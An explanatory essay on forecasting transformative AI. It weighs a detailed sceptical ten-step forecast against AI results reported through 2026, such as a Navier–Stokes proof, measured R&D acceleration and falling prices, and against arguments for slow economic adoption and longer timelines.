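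The researcher would also have to avoid using hindsight to decide which technologies had seemed important. *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* reports the economist Nathan Rosenberg's warning that people who saw the birth of the telephone, the laser and the computer often misjudged their effects. For example, Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. If the researcher counts such an invention among those expected to have a large impact because it later had one, high-impact technologies will look easier to build than they seemed at the time.

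## What the recent record of AI shows

Several AI sceptics published probabilities and detailed reasons a few years ago, so readers can compare their forecasts with later events. But AI is only one technology, and nobody yet knows how much work AGI will take.

### A forecast in ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made one of the most detailed sceptical forecasts in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They listed ten things that must all happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

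| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Doing one person's work costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
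| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the systems must already be in large-scale use by 2043. On that reading, self-driving vehicles that took over every driving job would not qualify, nor would software as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote well-cited scientific papers but cost too much to run.

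Their definition therefore includes much of the technology's impact. Davidson's AGI requires only software that can do cognitive work cheaply enough, without robots or new chip factories. The first three steps roughly cover that software and have a joint probability of 3.8%. Adding robots and mass production divides that probability by 3.6, and adding the five possible disruptions divides it by another 2.7. Most of the pessimism is thus about software and the cost of running it.

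Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave technical reasons for that pessimism, none of which depends on how much AGI would change the world. They estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, that the computer hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and that its cost-efficiency would improve no more than about 100-fold in 15 years. They also pointed out that, after a decade, a project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons still hadn't produced one that could crawl or eat. Of the 31 self-driving car forecasts they collected, 27 had already proved too optimistic, although companies had spent about $100 billion on the problem in a decade.

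Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that the risks of regulation and war would rise sharply if AGI looked close, because workers would fear for their jobs and a rival country might expect to lose its exports and military power soon. A high-impact technology could then arrive late even if it were easy to build, because people would try to stop it.

In a discussion of the essay, one critic objected that multiplying the probabilities of so many steps ignores how success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, the sum of five random numbers has about a 1 in 2 chance of being above average, but requiring each number to be above its own average gives 1 in 32. Sanders replied that each probability already assumed success in the earlier steps. That is a good answer to the objection that the steps aren't independent, but it is less convincing if some of the steps aren't necessary.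 Software that needed very little computing power, for example, could run on a modest number of chips, without a massive expansion of chip production.

### What AI had done by late 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians long did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop infinite speeds, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that such a flow can. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that a vortex then tightens and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

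About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours turning it into a form that a computer could check, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The 88 hours make the problem look much easier than it was, because the agents worked a combined 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work for one person. This is only a rough comparison, since nobody knows how an agent's hour compares with a mathematician's. OpenAI also began the effort after hearing rumours that two mathematicians had solved a related problem, and the credit is in dispute.

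The proof is strong evidence that AI can do some intellectual work that very few people can do. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a computer can check a proof line by line, and the work in most jobs can't be checked that way. The proof is also another example of something that was hard to find but has had little economic effect so far.

The pace of AI research is a second piece of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, progress on Anthropic's index of test scores since October 2025 had been 1.9 times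 as fast as the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research but was very unsure of that number. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in METR's comparison period. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

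The doubling surprised people who follow AI closely. The commentator Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

AI also became much cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Across the five tests, the price fell about 13-fold a year, compared with roughly 1.5-fold for computing power in general. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, and about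 half as fast two years later.

Roodman and Bye's result bears on the third step of the forecast, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered the least likely. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls 100-fold in less than two years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed 15 years for a 100-fold improvement, but they meant hardware alone and treated software gains separately, while the test prices reflect both. These prices also exist only for tasks that AI can already do.

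Reaching higher scores has meanwhile become more expensive. The cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. That rate compounds to about 500-fold over five years. Companies may be spending more because each advance is harder than the last, because they expect larger profits, or both. In any case, AI's rapid progress does not show that the work was easy, because companies paid for an enormous amount of it.

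These results don't refute the 0.4% forecast, because it runs to 2043 and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected stunning advances before then. But they do make the first three steps look considerably more likely than they did in 2023. If those three steps were certain and the other seven probabilities stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 10%. If the software also needed so few chips that the fifth step was certain, the total would be 23%. Almost all the remaining doubt would then be about robots, regulation, war, pandemics and depressions, rather than whether researchers could build the software.

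### Why the economy has changed less

Measures of AI's economic effect look much more modest. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, meaning software that writes text or makes images, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it, this use raised output per hour by between 0.125% and 0.875%. At the same rate, using AI in every working hour would have raised output per hour by only 25%. The systems have improved greatly since, so these figures are a poor guide to late 2026, but they show that many people can adopt a technology before it does much of their work.

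Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite these figures in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They blame safety concerns for much of the delay. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

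Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In their view, the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, and institutions take time to change. A forecaster could therefore agree with them about the economy and still expect researchers to build AGI soon.

They also argue that having to learn in the real world limits how fast AI can master some tasks. A program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Unlike slow adoption, this limit would make the software itself harder to build. It could also link difficulty to impact, if the tasks that matter most to the economy tend to be those where mistakes do serious harm.

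AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a detailed reply, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Driving therefore can't require decades of experience, and AI has been slow to master it because AI learns less from each example than people do. Researchers may be able to fix that. The reply makes a good case that no law of nature keeps AI slow, but it doesn't show how much work the improvement will take.

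The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest users affect the pace of adoption more than the most cautious ones do. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions. In a survey of legal professionals, the share using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But these figures, like the 40% figure for American adults, count someone who asks AI one question a month the same as someone who uses it all day.

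The reply's most important prediction is that AI companies will adopt AI before almost anyone else, because they know how to use it and face few rules. Events at Anthropic fit this prediction. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered the polls very weak evidence. The company overall was progressing about twice as fast. If the employees were right, AI could have sped up 55% of the work 12-fold and left the rest unchanged. The unchanged work would then have limited overall progress, much as slow construction held back the whole economy in The Gradient's example. Even in a company with strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, large gains on individual tasks seem to have produced a much smaller gain overall.

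Sales data are more recent than the 2024 survey. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic has grown about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold, so the average growth rate would rise even if neither company sped up. Still, customer spending on AI is growing rapidly, so AI's small economic effect in 2024 is weak evidence of how large the effect will be in 2030.

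### Erdil's case for longer timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts that AI will eventually transform the economy but expects this to take longer than most people in the field do. Erdil gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all the work people can do remotely, and a 30% chance of this happening within ten.

Erdil bases one argument on the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for remote work and treats revenue on that scale as a sign that AI has taken over the work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

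A moderate slowdown in revenue growth greatly increases the time needed to reach a given level. Suppose revenue has to double seven more times and the next doubling takes a year. At a steady pace, this takes seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil considers plausible, the second doubling takes 1.4 years, the seventh takes 8.5, and all seven take 26.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of technical progress because it depends on how quickly customers adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. A reader of the essay objected that Nvidia's sales measure spending on AI rather than the work AI does. Todd's figures didn't show the slowdown by 2026 either, though they cover different companies, and one or two years of data can't settle a forecast about the next twenty.

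Erdil also argues that as AI takes over more kinds of work, it will reach tasks where its advantage over people is smaller and each hour of work needs more computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than 10 times faster at longer tasks such as researching a question online. He connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are worst at the things evolution has made easy for us, such as seeing and moving.

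If Erdil is right, impact and difficulty are linked in AI, because a system that does more of the economy's work has to do more of the tasks that suit computers least. But those tasks explain the link, so a forecaster who knows how much computing each one needs learns nothing further about difficulty from the size of the economic effect.

Erdil also did not expect AI progress to speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, because researchers would run short of computing power and data for experiments. METR's finding counts against this, since the speed of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while most of the economy still relied on human labour. The finding counts much less against his doubts about a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively without many more chips. He gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress from better algorithms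 would become ten times faster for at least a few months with little growth in the supply of chips, and a doubling is well short of that.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060, at least a decade after his median for the automation of remote work. He and the "normal technology" writers disagree about a great deal, but both expect a long gap between capable software and a transformed economy.

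### How much one case should change a forecaster's mind

AI's rapid progress is at most weak evidence against the claim that high-impact technologies are, on average, harder to build, because AI is a single case.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, 70% of high-impact technologies are hard to build, and if it is false, 50% are. Suppose also that progress as fast as AI's in recent years is twice as likely if AGI is fairly easy as it is if AGI is hard. (All these numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio for the claim is then

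(0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.3 / 1.5 ≈ 0.87

The forecaster's belief in the claim should fall from 50% to 46%, and their belief that AGI in particular is hard should fall from 60% to 43%.

| How much likelier the progress is if AGI is easy | Belief in the general claim | Belief that AGI is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering the progress | 50% | 60% |
| Twice as likely | 46% | 43% |
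| Ten times as likely | 40% | 13% |
| Certain proof that AGI is easy | 37.5% | 0% |

Even certain proof that AI is easy to build would leave the general claim with a probability of 37.5%, because under that claim 30% of high-impact technologies are still easy to build. The choice of AI as a test case is another reason for caution. People are discussing AI in 2026 because it has advanced so quickly, and anyone who had picked fusion or atomically precise manufacturing would have reached the opposite conclusion.

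The amount of effort behind AI also makes the speed of its progress harder to interpret. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because there was so much to gain. If he was even partly right, then AGI arriving early would be only weak evidence that it was easy to build.

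### Why direct evidence can outweigh impact

A forecaster can use a technology's expected impact to place it in a broad group, but the technologies in that group vary greatly in how hard they are to build. Test results and prices are evidence about the technology itself, and they accumulate over time, whereas the fact that AGI would have a large impact is as informative now as it was in 1956.

Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds that AGI is hard to build and thinks large impacts are twice as common among hard technologies as among easy ones. AGI's expected impact then moves the odds to 2 to 1 that it is hard. If the forecaster then sees technical evidence that is ten times as likely when AGI is easy, the odds become 2 to 10, or a 17% chance that it is hard. Without the evidence from impact, the chance would be 9%. Expected impact still raises the estimate, but the technical evidence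 outweighs it. Davidson deliberately left such technical evidence out when estimating an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, so forecasters should treat that figure as a starting point and revise it.

The Navier–Stokes proof, METR's assessment and the falling prices all partly reflect the same improvements in language models. A forecaster who multiplied their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would become too confident that AGI is easy to build.

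Direct evidence can also mislead when forecasters assume that future systems will share the limits of present ones. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who in 2013 assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency. That assumption failed when later systems learned from examples instead. People made the opposite error with self-driving cars, expecting a finished product within a few years because early demonstrations were impressive.

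### Working out how hard each technology is

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that forecasters study much more closely how hard particular technologies are to build. Some people expect advanced AI to invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. It points out that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but have rarely worked out how much effort such inventions would need.

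Its method has three steps. The forecaster first defines one technology precisely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and send them onward. The forecaster then states assumptions about the AI that will do the work, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control. Finally, the forecaster estimates how long those workers would take, or what resources they would need. Changing the assumptions shows which matter most.

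Epoch AI knows of only one public example that fully fits its proposal. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size within weeks. Older engineering studies are similar but make no assumptions about AI.

The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky shows what such a calculation can achieve. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Tsiolkovsky worked out how a rocket's final speed depends on its fuel:

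final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass after burning the fuel)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to leave the Earth, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the climb. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket has to weigh about 13 times as much at launch as it does when empty. That is hard, but engineers can get close to it and make up the difference by dropping empty stages. Gunpowder's exhaust reaches only about 1 kilometre per second, so a gunpowder rocket would have to weigh more than 70,000 times as much at launch as when empty. Space travel would have changed the world just as much with either fuel, so no one could have used its expected impact to work out which rocket to build or how hard it would be.

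Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples and that a full list of such attempts might look much worse. A calculation like Tsiolkovsky's also shows only that there is a way to build something, not when anyone will succeed. Some of the inputs can be extremely uncertain, too. For the computing power of a human brain, Erdil uses 10^15 operations per second, Ray Kurzweil used about 10^16 in 1999, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used 10^20 to 10^21. All the Nvidia data-centre chips in the world at the end of 2024 had the computing power of about 4 million brains by Erdil's figure, but only four by the highest.

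That disagreement changes the forecast far more than any plausible likelihood ratio for impact would. Researchers can also reduce it by studying neurons and by measuring how much computing AI needs for tasks that people do well, such as recognising objects. In 2023, the critic of the ten-step forecast compared AI with human vision and argued that programs already matched it on many tests with vastly less computing than the highest figures implied.
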